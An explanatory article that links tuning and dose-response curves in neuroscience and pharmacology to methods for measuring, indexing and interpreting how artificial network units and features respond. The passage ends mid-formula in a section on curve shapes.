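# Tuning curves and dose-response curves of neural network features

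## What are tuning curves and dose-response curves?

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly a single neuron responds as one property of its input varies. The horizontal axis shows the property, such as the angle of a line, the pitch of a tone or the direction in which an animal moves its arm. The vertical axis shows the response, which for a living neuron is usually its firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) it produces per second. A dose-response curve is the same kind of graph, but the property that varies is an amount. The name comes from pharmacology, where the amount is the dose of a drug and the response is the drug's effect on a tissue or a patient.

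Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, consist of many small computing elements whose outputs researchers can measure exactly. They plot both kinds of curve for these elements too, to find out what a part of a network responds to and how its response changes with the strength of the input.

### Orientation in the visual cortex

The standard example of a tuning curve is orientation tuning, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered by accident in 1958. They were recording from single cells in the cat's visual cortex while showing the animals small light and dark spots, which work well on retinal cells. The cortical cells didn't respond. After several hours on one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel recalled in words reprinted in *The life of the cortical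 column*. The cell was responding to the slide's edge rather than the dot. The edge had cast a faint straight shadow on the retina, at an angle that happened to suit this cell.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, tested how a cell's response depends on the angle of a slit of light. They observed 45 cells in anaesthetised cats, each for two to nine hours. For every cell, they first located the receptive field, the patch of retina where light could change the cell's firing. They then shone a slit of light 1° wide and 8° long on one cell's receptive field and rotated the slit in steps. A horizontal slit had no effect. As the slit approached vertical, the cell began to respond, and its responses increased quickly to a maximum.

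The layout of the receptive field accounts for this. Light excited the cell in a narrow vertical strip and suppressed it in a region on either side. A vertical slit fell on the strip and missed the flanks, whereas a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and much of the flanks, so the two effects cancelled. A round spot 8° across, large enough to cover the whole field, was equally ineffective, although it delivered far more light. *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962) reported that turning the stimulus more than 5 to 10 degrees from the best angle was usually enough to greatly reduce or abolish the response. *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex* (1968) found that the decline was generally steeper in monkeys.

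These papers show spike records beside drawings of the slit. To get from there to a curve, an experimenter holds the stimulus fixed for a set time, counts the spikes, repeats the trial and takes the average, because the same stimulus rarely produces the same count twice. Dayan and Abbott (2000), in *Theoretical Neuroscience*, define the tuning curve as this average firing rate written as a function f(s) of one stimulus property s. For orientation they use a Gaussian, the familiar bell shape:

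f(s) = rmax × exp[ −½ ((s − smax) / σ)² ]

Here smax is the preferred orientation, the angle at which the cell fires most; rmax is the firing rate at that angle; and σ sets the width of the bell. For one cell in a cat's visual cortex, the best fit has rmax at about 52 spikes per second and σ at 14.7°. The formula then gives about 31 spikes per second for a bar tilted 15° away from the preferred angle, 7 at 30°, and less than 1 at 45°.

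### Dose and effect

The effect of most drugs grows with the dose until it reaches a plateau, and four quantities summarise this dose-response curve. The threshold is the smallest dose that has an effect. The ceiling is the effect at the plateau. The half-maximal dose, or EC50, produces half of the ceiling effect, and the slope describes how quickly the effect rises with the dose. The threshold is the least well defined of the four, because a smooth curve has no sharp corner where it starts to rise. *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* handles this by assuming a minimum effective dose, below which the drug does nothing, and connecting it to the plateau with straight segments.

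Two drugs can differ in their half-maximal dose, their maximum effect, or both. Pharmacologists distinguish the first difference, in potency, from the second, in efficacy. *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves* (Aronson, 2019) illustrates both with a family of related salts that make muscle contract. The hexyl salt produces the same contractions as the ethyl salt at lower concentrations, so it is more potent. The heptyl, octyl and nonyl salts don't produce the full contraction at any concentration, so they have lower efficacy. Neurons can differ in the same two ways. One cell may start responding at a lower stimulus level than another but have a lower maximum firing rate.

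The mathematics goes back to the British physiologist Archibald Vivian Hill. *The quantitative analysis of drug-receptor interactions* (Colquhoun, 2006) dates quantitative pharmacology to 1909, when Hill derived a simple saturating curve while studying nicotine and curare. The Hill equation came out of his work on how haemoglobin takes up oxygen. *The Hill equation and the origin of quantitative pharmacology*, by Gesztelyi, Zsuga and colleagues, dates its publication to 22 January 1910 and classes it as an empirical model, one that describes the data without requiring much knowledge of the underlying mechanism.

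Hugo Schulz had proposed a biphasic dose-response curve, in which low doses stimulate and high doses inhibit, rather than one that only rises. According to *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine*, Alfred J. Clark respectfully criticised a rival theory backed by a Nobel laureate in his influential 1937 handbook, but did not show Schulz the same respect.

### The saturating curve

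Vision scientists use Hill's equation for the response of a cell to contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern, which runs from 0% for a uniform grey to 100% for the strongest possible pattern:

R = Rmax cⁿ / (cⁿ + C50ⁿ)

R is the response, c the contrast and Rmax the ceiling. C50, the half-saturation point, is the contrast at which the response reaches half the ceiling, and it corresponds to EC50 in pharmacology. The exponent n controls the steepness. In vision science the formula is called the Naka-Rushton equation, after the physiologists who reported recordings from the tench retina in *S-potentials from colour units in the retina of fish (Cyprinidae)* (1966). The names Hill and Naka-Rushton rarely appear together, but *Electroretinographic features of the retinopathy, globe enlarged (rge) chick phenotype* fits electrical responses from the eyes of chicks with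 "a 3-parameter Hill equation, also known as a Naka-Rushton function in vision ...".

Suppose a cell has Rmax = 100 spikes per second, n = 2 and C50 = 20%. At a contrast of 10%, the response is 100 × 10² / (10² + 20²) = 100 × 100 / 500 = 20 spikes per second. The table lists the other values, calculated the same way, alongside those of two cells that differ only in the exponent n.

| Contrast | Response, n = 1 | Response, n = 2 | Response, n = 4 |
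|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 20 | 6 |
| 20% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 67 | 80 | 94 |
| 80% | 80 | 94 | 99.6 |

In the middle column, the first doubling of contrast adds 30 spikes per second, the second adds another 30, and the third adds only 14. All three cells respond equally at 20% contrast because they have the same C50. A larger exponent n makes the response rise over a narrower range of contrast. Dividing the response R by its distance from the maximum, Rmax − R, gives R / (Rmax − R) = (c / C50)ⁿ. For the response to go from 10% to 90% of the maximum, the left side must grow from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Contrast must therefore rise 81-fold when n = 1, ninefold when n = 2, and threefold when n = 4. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope n. Aronson calls this line a Hill plot, and pharmacologists call n the Hill coefficient.

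The shape of such a curve depends on the dose axis. With n = 1 and a linear axis, the curve gets less steep from the start, so it has no S shape. *Quantification of signal amplification for receptors* points out that the same data look sigmoid on a logarithmic axis, which most pharmacologists use. An S shape on a logarithmic axis is therefore not evidence of a threshold.

Experimenters adjust the formula to their data. *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding*, a study of the macaque's visual area V4, adds a constant for firing that occurs without a stimulus. *Eccentricity-dependent temporal contrast tuning in human visual cortex measured with fMRI*, which uses human brain scans, fixes n at 2 and measures changes in sensitivity by C50 alone. When C50 falls, the whole curve moves to the left, so less contrast is needed for the same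 response. If C50 in the worked example dropped from 20% to 10%, a contrast of 10% would evoke 50 spikes per second instead of 20.

The fitted maximum, Rmax, can also be higher than any response the experimenter observed. The example cell reaches 96 at full contrast, close to its Rmax of 100, but with a C50 of 60% it would reach only 74. For this reason, *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* defines the maximum as the fitted curve's value at 100% contrast and redefines the half-saturation point to match.

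None of this explains why a response levels off. One candidate mechanism is divisive normalisation, in which the pooled activity of neighbouring neurons divides a neuron's own response. In *The neural code*, lecture slides from University College London, Harris lists formulas that first described data and later led to a theory, as Kepler's ellipses led to Newton's gravitation. Harris puts three question marks in place of a theory for the normalisation equation.

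### Amounts and positions

Contrast and orientation are both continuous properties of a striped pattern, but contrast is an amount, while orientation is a position on a circle. At zero contrast there is no visible pattern, and any two contrasts can be ranked from lower to higher. No angle means that orientation is absent, and a bar at 80° doesn't have more orientation than a bar at 40°. Rotating a bar by 180° returns it to the same orientation. Hue is also a position on a circle.

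The pharmacologist's four quantities require a stimulus that varies in amount. A threshold is a distance from zero, a ceiling is what the response approaches as the stimulus grows, and a half-maximal dose needs a scale on which doses have sizes. Orientation is not an amount, so the useful quantities are the preferred angle and the width of the bell. In *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*, the researchers measured both kinds of curve at the same recording sites. They varied the contrast of a pattern at the preferred orientation and fitted the Naka-Rushton equation. They then varied the orientation at full contrast and fitted a von Mises function, a bell curve wrapped around a circle.

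If a curve only rises, each response corresponds to a single stimulus strength, so the strength can be worked out from the response. *Matching visual induction effects on screens of different size* relies on this property of the Naka-Rushton equation for the light-sensitive cells of the eye. A bell-shaped curve lacks this property because stimuli on either side of its peak can produce the same response. The cat cell described above, for example, fires at about 31 spikes per second whether the bar leans 15° to the left or 15° to the right. Contrast also changes the cell's firing, so a fainter bar at the preferred angle might produce 31 spikes per second too.

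Number and severity, like contrast, can increase from zero. A picture can contain no dots, five dots or fifty, and an illness can be absent, mild or grave. Severity is harder to work with because its steps have no agreed size. An experimenter can order "mild", "moderate" and "severe" and check that a response rises from each to the next, but the steepness of the curve will depend on how far apart the experimenter places them on the axis.

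Knowing whether a property is an amount is not enough to predict the shape of the curve. Width is an amount, but some of the monkey cells that Hubel and Wiesel studied responded more as a slit widened up to a best width, and then their responses fell sharply. Dayan and Abbott fit an S-shaped curve to the responses of a cat neuron that signals retinal disparity, the offset between an object's images in the two eyes, even though disparity is a position to either side of the point where the eyes are looking rather than an amount.

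### The parts of an artificial network

A *unit* is one artificial neuron, which is much simpler than a biological one. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight* (a number adjusted during training), then adds the products and a constant to get a single number, its *pre-activation*. A fixed rule, the nonlinearity, converts the pre-activation into the unit's output, or *activation*. The vertical axis of a network's tuning curve shows activation instead of firing rate.

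The most common simple nonlinearity is the *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuroscientists call the same operation half-wave rectification. Dayan and Abbott use it for cells in the motor cortex because the best-fitting curve can fall below zero, which is impossible for a firing rate. As an example, suppose a ReLU unit receives only the contrast of an image, in per cent, with a weight of 2 and a constant of −30. Contrasts of 10, 20, 40 and 80% give pre-activations of −10, 10, 50 and 130, so the activations are 0, 10, 50 and 130. The unit has a true threshold at 15% contrast, and the ReLU sets no upper limit on its activation. If a ReLU unit's response levels off as the input grows, the cause must be in the numbers that reach the unit.

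Units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer works on activations from the layers before it. A language model is a network trained to predict text. Its input is a sequence of words or word fragments, and the property an experimenter varies might be a number mentioned in a sentence.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single unit represents a feature. For example, some image networks contain curve detectors, which are units that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. Often many units together represent a feature, and each of them also helps represent other things. Researchers then look for a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the units of a layer, and define the feature's activation as the amount of that pattern present on a given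 input.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network used to find such directions. It takes the activations of one layer and learns to rebuild them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which may hold far more entries than the layer has units. Training penalises inaccurate copies and the use of many entries at once. Each entry is a direction and has an activation on every input, though it is zero on most of them. Researchers can therefore plot a tuning curve for an entry as they would for a unit.

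In *steering*, the feature is the dose. While the model is running, a researcher multiplies the feature's direction by some strength and adds it to a layer's activations, and the model continues from the altered values. Repeating this at several strengths gives a curve of some measure of the model's output against the added strength. Unlike an ordinary tuning curve, which shows how the input affects the feature, this curve shows how the feature affects what the model does, and the two can differ in shape.

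### Why a list of the strongest inputs is not enough

A quick way to find out what a unit does is to run many images or texts through the network and look at the twenty or so inputs that activate the unit most. If all of them are pictures of dogs, the natural label is "dog". The list is easy to make and often suggestive, but it includes only the unit's strongest responses.

If a response only rises with contrast, the list contains almost no information about the curve. At 10% contrast, the example cell, with a C50 of 20%, responds at 20, while an otherwise identical cell with a C50 of 60% responds at about 3. Both cells respond most to the highest contrast and least to the lowest, so they produce the same top twenty from any set of patterns, as does every other curve that rises throughout, however steep. With bell-shaped tuning, the list does show the preferred value, but it shows little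 about the width of the curve, because a large collection has plenty of nearly vertical bars, which will fill the top places whether the unit is narrowly or broadly tuned.

A unit's middling responses can also come from a different kind of image than its strongest responses. If a unit has an activation of 90 for dogs and 40 for the fronts of cars, its list of top-activating images will contain only dogs, provided the collection has enough of them. Later layers still receive the 40 whenever the front of a car appears.

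Dayan and Abbott distinguish two procedures. To measure a tuning curve, an experimenter chooses stimuli and averages the responses to each one. The complementary procedure starts from a response, such as a spike, and averages the stimuli that came before it. A list of top inputs comes from a version of the second procedure that keeps only the most extreme responses. To learn what happens at low and moderate strengths, an experimenter has to present stimuli at those strengths.

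A tuning curve covers only the property that the experimenter thought to vary. For example, Hubel and Wiesel classed 53 of 272 macaque cells as hypercomplex, meaning their response drops when a line grows too long. They suspected the true share was higher, because in their early experiments they had not known such cells existed and so had not systematically varied the line's length.

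## How is the tuning curve of a network unit measured?

To measure a unit's tuning curve, a researcher prepares a series of inputs that differ in one property, runs each one through the network and records the unit's activation. The code takes only a few lines, but choosing the inputs is harder, because badly chosen inputs can give a clean curve for a unit that doesn't respond to the property.

### Choosing the unit and the property

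An image network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, and the grid of outputs is a *channel*. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* treats one position in one channel as the unit, by analogy with a neuron that has its own receptive field. The stimulus then has to fall on the part of the image that position covers.

A unit in a language model produces a separate activation for every *token*, the word or word fragment processed at one step, so the researcher also has to choose which token to measure. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied how OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, represents Python elements such as loops, and always measured the activation at the element's first token. That token can vary with indentation. The word "for" at the start of a line and the same word after an indent are different tokens, and their input vectors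 are about as unrelated as those of a random pair. A researcher who compared loops at different indentation depths would therefore partly be comparing two different tokens.

The property to vary usually comes from a hypothesis, which may be based on the unit's strongest inputs or on a result in neuroscience. Varying two properties together gives a tuning landscape instead of a curve. Neuroscientists have often chosen their cells with a property already in mind. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) point out in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* that experimenters often kept a cell because it responded to a test bar while they were moving the electrode. In a network, researchers can measure every unit (147,456 in Wilam's case) and select afterwards.

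### Making the stimuli

Drawn images give the most control. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) tested orientation with striped patterns, called gratings, at eight angles. A unit may respond only when a light stripe falls on a particular spot, so the study used several stripe positions at each angle and kept the largest response.

A network trained on photographs may have had no gratings in its training data, so its response to a grating may be a poor guide to how it responds to photographs. Comparing the strength of the two responses is a partial check. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a network trained to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex. Throughout the network, gratings and moving patterns produced activations about as large as those produced by a 100-second natural video. These stimuli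 are therefore not too weak to drive the network, but they could still drive it in an unusual way.

Transformed photographs stay closer to the training data. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, on rotated objects. It repeated the test with a scooter, one of the trained categories, because one of the other objects was a wire-like shape unlike anything in the training data. Rotating a square photograph inside a fixed frame leaves blank wedges at the corners that change with the angle. Cropping every version to the same circle removes them.

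An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used one with 4,096 input numbers to search for pictures that activate a unit strongly. Changing those numbers in small steps from one setting to another would also give a graded series, perhaps of a dog turning its head. The pictures look natural, but other properties may change along with the intended one. For example, the background may brighten as the head turns. The experimenter therefore has to measure the intended property in the finished pictures, along with any others likely to explain the unit's response.

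For text, the simplest method is a template with one value left open. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40. Only the number changes, so the curve is easy to read, but it describes responses to that one sentence only. Wilam regards templates as too rigid and passages from real text as too loose, because nobody can state what else varies between the passages. Wilam's alternative is a program that generates prompts by sampling the surrounding names, nesting, length and neighbouring statements at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files, and logs every choice.

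Wilam also used the log to test how much these surroundings matter. Re-weighting the logged factors to other proportions typically changed the measured responses 2.3 times as much as drawing new prompts at the original rates. A unit's measured response to a loop therefore depends partly on the chosen mixture of loops.

An experimenter can use existing pictures or texts, sorted by how strongly they activate the unit, instead of constructing new ones. Examples from every level of activation are more informative than the top twenty. But the experimenter hasn't controlled the property being studied, so someone has to rate each example for it afterwards, and everything else about the examples varies freely.

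### Holding the rest constant and covering the range

If all dots are the same size, a picture with more dots also has a larger dark area, so a unit that responds to darkness will appear to respond to number. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a common remedy, which Nasr and colleagues used in an earlier experiment. They drew dots according to three sets of rules and made seven images for each of 16 numbers under each set, 336 in all. They kept only the units whose responses changed significantly with the number of dots but not with the set of rules. This filter can wrongly keep some units whose responses do depend on the set of rules, because seven images per condition may be too few for a small difference to reach significance.

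In text, larger numbers tend to have more digits, and more severe descriptions are often longer. Wu and colleagues present each number both as a digit ("17") and as a word ("seventeen"), because a detector for particular digits would lose its tuning curve when the format changes. Wilam tested the effect of length by padding the prompts. For most Python elements, padding changed the readings of only a few per cent of the neurons, but for the statements "for" and "with" it changed the readings of about half.

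Wilam also needed to separate a response to loops from a response to the word "for", so he or she used a control set in which the word appears in a comment, a string or a name, surrounded by a similar mix of code. Subtracting the average activation on the control set from the average on the loops removes whatever the word contributes by itself. For eight compound statements, including "for", the surrounding code in the two sets differed by more than the design allowed, which Wilam lists as a limitation of the results.

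A range that is too narrow can hide a peak. Suppose a unit has bell-shaped tuning for number, with a peak of 1 at 18 and a width σ of 6. Its activation is 0.02 for the number 1, 0.10 for 5, 0.41 for 10 and 0.14 for 30, so an experimenter who stops at 10 will report a response that only rises. The remedy is to extend the range until the response clearly falls or the stimuli stop making sense, and to accept a peak only if it lies well inside the range. Wu and colleagues required peaks to lie between 5 and 36 on their scale of 1 to 40.

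Coarse steps cause a similar problem. To measure direction tuning in living neurons, Mazurek and colleagues recommend at least eight trials at steps of 45°, or four trials at steps of 22.5°. In a network, each extra step requires one more run, so there is little reason to use coarse steps.

### Recording and normalising

A ReLU unit's pre-activation is worth recording along with its activation, because only the pre-activation shows how far a stimulus fell short of the threshold.

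Raw activations are hard to compare between units because a change of 0.5 is large for a unit that usually varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. Wilam therefore measures each neuron's mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ on ordinary code and converts an activation x into z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀. If a neuron averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an activation of 3.5 has a z-score of 2.5. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* also reports z-scores, but computes the mean and standard deviation from the test images, so adding or removing images changes every value.

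Normalising can reverse a conclusion. Wilam tracked neurons' responses to 169 Python elements through the model's training. The response shrank for 148 of the elements when measured in raw units, but grew for 144 when measured in standard deviations, because the neurons' ordinary variation was shrinking too. Wilam's rule is to judge the size of a response in raw units and use normalised values to compare neurons.

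### Selectivity indices

An index reduces a curve to one number, so that researchers can compare thousands of units. For orientation, the usual one compares the response at the preferred angle with the response at right angles to it:

OSI = (R_pref − R_orth) / (R_pref + R_orth)

Suppose a unit has activations of 10, 4, 2 and 4 for bars at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Its orientation selectivity index is (10 − 2) / (10 + 2) = 0.67. Some researchers divide by R_pref (here 10) alone, which gives 0.8 for the same unit, so values from different papers aren't always comparable.

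This index ignores the angles in between. An alternative uses all of them:

L = |Σ R(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

Each response becomes an arrow whose length is the response and whose direction is twice the bar's angle, because a bar returns to the same orientation after 180°. In the example, the arrows for 45° and 135° are equally long and point in opposite directions, so they cancel. The arrows for 0° and 90° also point in opposite directions, but their lengths differ by 8. Dividing this difference by the total response of 20 gives L = 0.4. If the responses at 45° and 135° were 8 instead of 4, the OSI would still be 0.67, but L would fall to 0.29 because the tuning is broader.

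Mazurek and colleagues prefer L because it is less sensitive to noise. They simulated a cell with no orientation tuning and averaged ten noisy trials per direction. The version of the simple index that divides by R_pref was 0.58, although L was small. The simple index was high because the "preferred" angle is whichever one scored highest, so chance differences count as tuning. The two indices also give very different values for the same neurons. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* kept only neurons with L above 0.25 from a model of visual cortex, and their OSI ranged from 0.43 to 0.99.

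The same kind of ratio works for categories, with the average response to faces, for example, in place of R_pref and the average response to other objects in place of R_orth. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* subtracts the unit's response to a blank image, then counts the unit as face-selective if the ratio exceeds 1/3, which means that it responds at least twice as strongly to faces. Negative responses can push the ratio above its intended maximum of 1. For example, averages of 3 for faces and −2 for objects give 5 / 1 = 5, so the paper sets such cases to 1. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021), which applies a similar ratio to units that respond to distance, uses absolute values instead. It also calculates the index for random responses, a useful baseline for any index that can't go below zero.

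A unit with a high ratio can still be a poor detector. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 10% of lamp pictures and 0.1% of other pictures, and 0 on the rest. Its averages are 1 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.98. In a collection of 1,000 lamp pictures and 999,000 others, the unit responds to 100 lamp pictures and 999 others. Gale and colleagues found similar behavior in AlexNet. The units with the highest selectivity missed most pictures of their supposed object, responded to many other pictures, or both. They recommend measures that count hits and false alarms. One of these, informedness, adds the share of lamp pictures that activate the unit to the share of other pictures that don't, and subtracts 1. The unit in the example scores 0.1 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.099.

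The opposite error is also possible. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) notes that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low ratio. The paper therefore repeats its analysis with mutual information, which measures how much the response reveals about the class.

A further index, *d-prime*, takes account of how much the responses vary within each group:

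d′ = (μ_A − μ_B) / √[(σ_A² + σ_B²) / 2]

Here μ is the average response to a group of stimuli and σ is its standard deviation. If a unit averages 8 for faces and 5 for objects, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, d′ is 3 and the two sets of responses hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 3, d′ is 1 and they overlap a great deal. The ratio index is 0.23 in both cases. Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* uses the d′ formula but calls it a face selectivity index, the name that other papers give to the ratio.

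### Fitting a curve or reading it off the data

The researcher can then fit a formula to the plotted points. For orientation tuning, Mazurek and colleagues use the bell-shaped curve plus a constant for the response that remains at all angles. The bell's width at half height, measured from the peak to one side, is √(ln 4) × σ, or about 1.18σ. For the cat cell with a σ of 14.7°, this is about 17°. They warn that standard software often fits the data poorly when the fit is unconstrained.

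Fitting assumes that the formula has the right shape. Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation*, tested this assumption on neurons in area MT of the macaque's visual cortex, which respond to the direction of moving dots. They measured responses to 12 directions, 30° apart, and fitted eight formulas. By the usual test of fit, nearly every formula was acceptable for nearly every cell. But for one neuron, the position of a peak differed by up to 64° between formulas, and some conclusions about the effects of attention also depended on which formula was used. When the researchers simulated data from a known formula with realistic noise, they couldn't identify that formula from the quality of the fit.

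Their alternative is to apply simple rules to the measured points. The preferred direction is the one with the highest average response, and the width is the distance between the points where the response drops below a chosen fraction of the peak. In most cases the results agreed with those from fitted curves. The rules are less precise than curve fitting because they can only place the peak at one of the 12 measured directions.

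A researcher can sample a network unit's response at every degree, so model-free description is a sensible default, especially because the curves can be irregular. The AlexNet and VGG-16 units that responded to rotated objects typically had several peaks, which a single fitted bell curve would have merged into one. A fitted formula is still useful for comparing many units whose curves share a shape, or for estimating a quantity that the formula defines, such as C50.

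### Selecting and scoring on separate data

If a researcher measures 10,000 untuned units whose scores vary by chance with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be close to 4. On new data, that unit's expected score is 0. A tuning curve drawn from the same data used to pick the unit will therefore make the unit look more tuned than it is.

Wu and colleagues measured this effect for neurons selective for particular concepts. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used for selection but about 2 on held-out data, where for several concepts it fell below the value for made-up concepts. Selection can also favour one shape of curve. For example, ranking units by their correlation with a straight line misses number units whose curves peak in the middle.

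The remedy is to choose units on one part of the data and draw their curves from another. What this tests depends on how the data are split. Choosing units on even numbers and testing them on odd ones shows whether the curve holds between the measured points, but if every prompt uses the same sentence, it can't show whether the curve holds when the sentence is reworded. Wilam's two separately drawn sets of prompts gave almost identical results, but both used the same eight basic code structures for each Python element, so the agreement showed only that the results held when the structures' surroundings changed. Wilam now estimates error by resampling the structures.

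As another check, Wilam shuffled the labels of loop prompts and control prompts and repeated the whole calculation for 31 elements. For every element, the real response was at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled responses.

### Variation without noise

In the simplest case, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021, *Neural tuning and representational geometry*) write a neuron's response on one trial as r = f(θ) + ε, where f(θ) is the tuning curve and ε is noise that averages to zero over repeated trials. In the MT neurons that Helmer and colleagues studied, the noise typically had a standard deviation of 38% of the mean in one experiment and 72% in another.

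A trained network normally has no such noise. The same input gives the same activation every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so repeating a stimulus adds no information. This holds for chatbots too, because the randomness in their replies comes from the choice of the next word, after the network has computed its activations. When a unit's activations differ across a hundred prompts that all contain the number 7, the unit is responding to something else in those prompts, which a further experiment could identify.

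Some formulas therefore don't work for networks. In *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, the σ in d′ is the variation across repeated showings of one face. That σ is zero in a network, so any difference in response between two faces would give an infinite d′. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* instead computes σ across different images, which also works for networks.

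If a neuron's noise is constant, how precisely its response distinguishes two nearby stimuli depends on the squared slope of its tuning curve divided by the variance of the noise. Without noise, even a shallow slope distinguishes them perfectly, provided nothing else about the input changes. For a network unit, the useful comparison is between the slope and the variation in response caused by irrelevant properties of the input.

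### The averaging artefact

Because the variation between prompts has causes, averaging over it can produce a curve that no single prompt shows. Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts, each describing a symptom whose severity can be set from 1 to 10. In the first prompt, the unit switches from 0 to 1 at severity 1, in the second at severity 2, and so on up to 10. The average rises in a straight line, although the unit responds to each prompt with a single jump.

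| Dose | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that switches at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt that switches at 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt that switches at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In each of the ten prompts, the unit switches from off to on at a particular severity. The switching points differ across prompts, so the average activation rises in a straight line whose slope reflects how widely those points are scattered. This line correctly predicts the average activation over these prompts, but a researcher who plots only the average will wrongly report that the unit measures severity in fine gradations.

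The individual values distinguish a graded unit from one that switches abruptly at a different dose for each prompt. At a dose of 5, half of the prompts give 0 and half give 1, whereas a graded unit would give values near 0.5. Plotting each prompt as a thin line behind the average is usually enough to show this. The researcher can also align the curves at their switching points before averaging, which restores the abrupt step. Bell-shaped curves have the same problem, since narrow bells with scattered peaks average to one broad bell.

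### Finding the property automatically

All of these steps require the researcher to have already chosen which stimulus property to vary. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to find the property from the activations in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They define a *tuning dimension* as a stimulus property that accounts for much of the variation in the activations of a group of units.

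The researchers run a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and record the activations of all the channels in one layer at a random position in each image. They then use a standard statistical technique to look for a small number of directions that account for the variation. For each direction, they take points between the lowest and highest values observed and convert each point back into a full set of activations. They adjust an artificial image until it produces approximately those activations. A person then looks along the resulting row of pictures to see what changes.

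To test whether this works, the researchers built a layer with known properties. Its 28 striped filters differed in stripe spacing, angle and phase (the placement of light and dark). Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values vary independently of each other, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires the directions to be at right angles, did not recover the stripes' angle. Two other techniques recovered none of the three. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis recovered every property they expected from earlier studies of those layers, including several colour contrasts.

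The last step depends on human judgement, and Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since people more readily notice changes they expect. The filters with known answers are good evidence for the method, but the expected properties of InceptionV1 came from other researchers' manual classification of its units. Later layers have at least 192 channels, each row of pictures takes about two minutes to interpret, and nobody has a clear list of properties to expect there. The method also describes a group of units, so drawing a tuning curve for a single unit still requires stimuli, controls and a held-out test for each property the method suggests.

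## What shapes do the curves take, and what does each shape encode?

Six shapes recur among the tuning curves researchers have drawn for neural networks: a ramp that starts at a threshold, a curve that levels off, a step, a bell, a two-sided curve that runs from negative to positive, and a wave. The shape limits what later layers can recover from the unit. For example, they can recover an amount from a ramp, but only the remainder after dividing that amount by the period from a wave.

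### Ramps, plateaus and steps

A ReLU unit that reads a single quantity s has the response

f(s) = ReLU(w(s − s₀))

With a positive weight w, the activation encodes how far s exceeds the threshold s₀, and all values below s₀ give the same zero.

The memory cells of an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, have no ReLU but can form ramps too. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) trained LSTMs on strings that interleave six kinds of bracket. In one network, six of the eight hidden units became counters, whose values moved in even steps as brackets of one kind opened and closed. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) describes a cell with a falling ramp, which starts each line of text at a high value and decays with every character until the line ends.

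Subtracting one ramp from another gives a plateau. ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) is 0 up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2 and stays there. The smooth version is the logistic function,

f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − s₀)))

where k sets the steepness. The Naka-Rushton equation is this same function with the logarithm of contrast in place of s. An LSTM's gates, which control what its memory cells keep, are logistic units. The 2015 paper counts a gate as saturated when its activation is below 0.1 or above 0.9, which means that its pre-activation is more than 2.2 away from zero. Beyond that point, even a large change in s barely alters the response.

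If k is large enough, the whole rise fits between two neighbouring stimuli and the curve becomes a step, which encodes only yes or no. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, while studying how it decides where to end a line in text with a fixed line width. Its "break predictor" features are active only if the next word is too long for the remaining space. With eight characters left, "aluminum." is too long but "tin" is not. A step can also go down. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports neurons that never activate after the first few tokens of a text.

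### Bumps and two-sided curves

A ReLU unit that reads s through one linear coordinate can't have a peak. As s grows, ws + b moves in one direction only, and the ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. A bump therefore needs a second layer that combines several ramps, as in ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3):

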